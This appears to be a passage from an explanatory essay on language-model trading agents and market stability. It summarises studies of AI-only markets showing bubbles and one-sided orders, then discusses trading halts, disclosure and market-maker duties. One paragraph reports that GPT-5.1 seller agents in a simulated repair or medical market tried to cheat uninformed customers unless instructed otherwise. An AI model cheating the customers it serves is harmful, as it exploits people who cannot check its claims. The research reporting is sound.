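Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, studied how such models trade with each other in markets without people. Each single-model market had 20 copies of one of 14 language models. A share paid 0.7 units a round on average and cash earned 5% interest, so the share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout.

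Averaged over all the markets, prices rose above 14 and then fell back, as they do with people. The models forecast that recent price rises would continue, and traded on those forecasts more consistently than human investors do. But results varied widely between models. Prices stayed almost exactly at 14 with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, but were typically off by more than 10 with the older Llama 3.1 70B. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to which current models would cause bubbles.

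Mixed markets had 12 agents from each of two models. Adding DeepSeek V3 agents to a market of bubble-prone GPT-4o Mini agents made prices much more accurate. In some other pairings, mispricing was about as bad as in markets made up only of the more bubble-prone model. So a market isn't reliably stable just because a minority, or even half, of its agents are less prone to bubbles. Instructions had a clearer effect. Telling agents to avoid particular biases shrank the bubbles, while telling them to indulge those biases made the bubbles larger. A firm that expects to profit from a bubble has little reason to tell its agents to avoid these biases.

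Using several models may also provide less variety than it seems to. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, put five agents from each of three small models into a market and changed only the wording of company news. When a layoff announcement included an explanation, the share of orders from Mistral agents rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, though they were still a third of the agents. Over 30 matched runs, total orders went from 54 more sells than buys to 55 more buys than sells.

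The risk of instability was clearer when all the agents shared one model. After news that a company was issuing shares, markets of only Mistral agents produced only buy orders, and markets of only Qwen agents produced only sell orders. The researchers did not measure effects on prices, so these one-sided orders suggest a risk of instability but do not show that it occurred. A follow-up with six new events confirmed that wording affects which models trade, although the same models gained under two different wordings in only three of the events.

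An agent's objective also matters in markets for services. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets where sellers know what a customer needs and the customer doesn't, as in car repair or medicine. Sellers running on GPT-5.1 tried to cheat customers unless the researchers told them to care about others' results. Sellers instructed to maximize the total benefit were honest, but in one-off encounters they charged ruinously low prices. A private company probably wouldn't choose that objective voluntarily.

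None of these language-model markets included a human trader, so they can't show whether people would calm such agents, copy them or learn to exploit them. The experiments that did include people mostly used simple programs, or participants were only told that a program might be present.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) tested markets that mixed people with trained agents, though the agents were not language models. The traders bet on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Mixed markets generally predicted the results as well as agent-only markets or better, except in marketing and education. Because each field had only five studies, this is modest evidence that people can add useful knowledge. The evidence also concerns accuracy rather than stability, and almost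 no research has tested how people adapt to language-model traders.

### Trading halts

Since private agents have little reason to protect the market, exchanges and regulators have to change the rules or the rewards. A trading halt, for example, gives buyers time to arrive. On 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing fits a shortage of buyers better than a sudden change in what the companies were worth.

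Brunnermeier and Pedersen analyse a halt followed by an auction in which all orders trade at one price. Such a halt can make prices much steadier without helping the seller. In the earlier example, the rival no longer gains by selling alongside the fund, because the price doesn't fall step by step. The fund sells its 8 shares at 108, so the lowest price is 108 instead of 100, and the price then rises to 110. But the fund still receives 864, the same as when the rival preyed on it. The 32 that the rival would have gained goes to the long-term investors who buy the shares.

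Trading halts work badly if they cover only one market. Chilton describes how arbitrageurs, who trade on price differences between markets, spread the disruption to other markets within minutes. A short halt also does little against a bubble that builds slowly, and nothing against pricing software that keeps prices high.

### Disclosure

An investor who publishes a selling rule may attract traders who exploit it, even though other drivers benefit when a fleet operator publishes its cars' driving rule. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, traders take smaller initial positions if they expect to have to reveal them in a crisis. With three traders and a 30% chance that one of them will have to sell, each fills 85% of its capacity if it expects to reveal its position and 90% if it doesn't. Brunnermeier and Pedersen suggest publishing information late, or only in summary, and spreading it widely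 so that no small group can exploit it.

Farjam and Kirchkamp propose a different kind of disclosure, which is to remind people that they share the market with algorithms. This is easy to do, but the later experiments give little reason to rely on it. Confidential reports to a regulator are more promising because they reveal nothing to predatory traders. Li and Bandyopadhyay's results suggest that the regulator would need to know which models each firm has installed and also which models' orders reach the market, especially after major news.

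### Market-maker duties

Market makers are the closest financial counterpart to cars that damp traffic waves. They buy when others rush to sell and sell when others rush to buy, so they can absorb a disturbance instead of passing it on. Some have agreed with exchanges to keep trading orderly, but many fast traders trade in much the same way with no obligation to continue when it becomes risky.

In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) tested algorithms that post standing offers in a laboratory market. The total gains from trading were higher than in markets with only people, but the algorithms captured the whole increase. That looks unfair to the human traders, but it also means that private firms will post these offers in normal conditions without being forced to. A duty to keep posting them is needed for bad days, when the firms would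 rather leave the market.

Such a duty has to limit how far a firm's offers can be from the current price, or the firm could comply by offering to buy at a price no seller would accept. Firms also have to be able to afford it. Absorbing a quarter of the May 2010 sale would have meant buying more than $1 billion of contracts in 20 minutes while the price was falling. An exchange could pay firms for accepting this risk, for example through lower fees in normal times, and cap the amount they must buy. The exchange would still need to halt trading if sales exceeded what firms had to buy under the cap.
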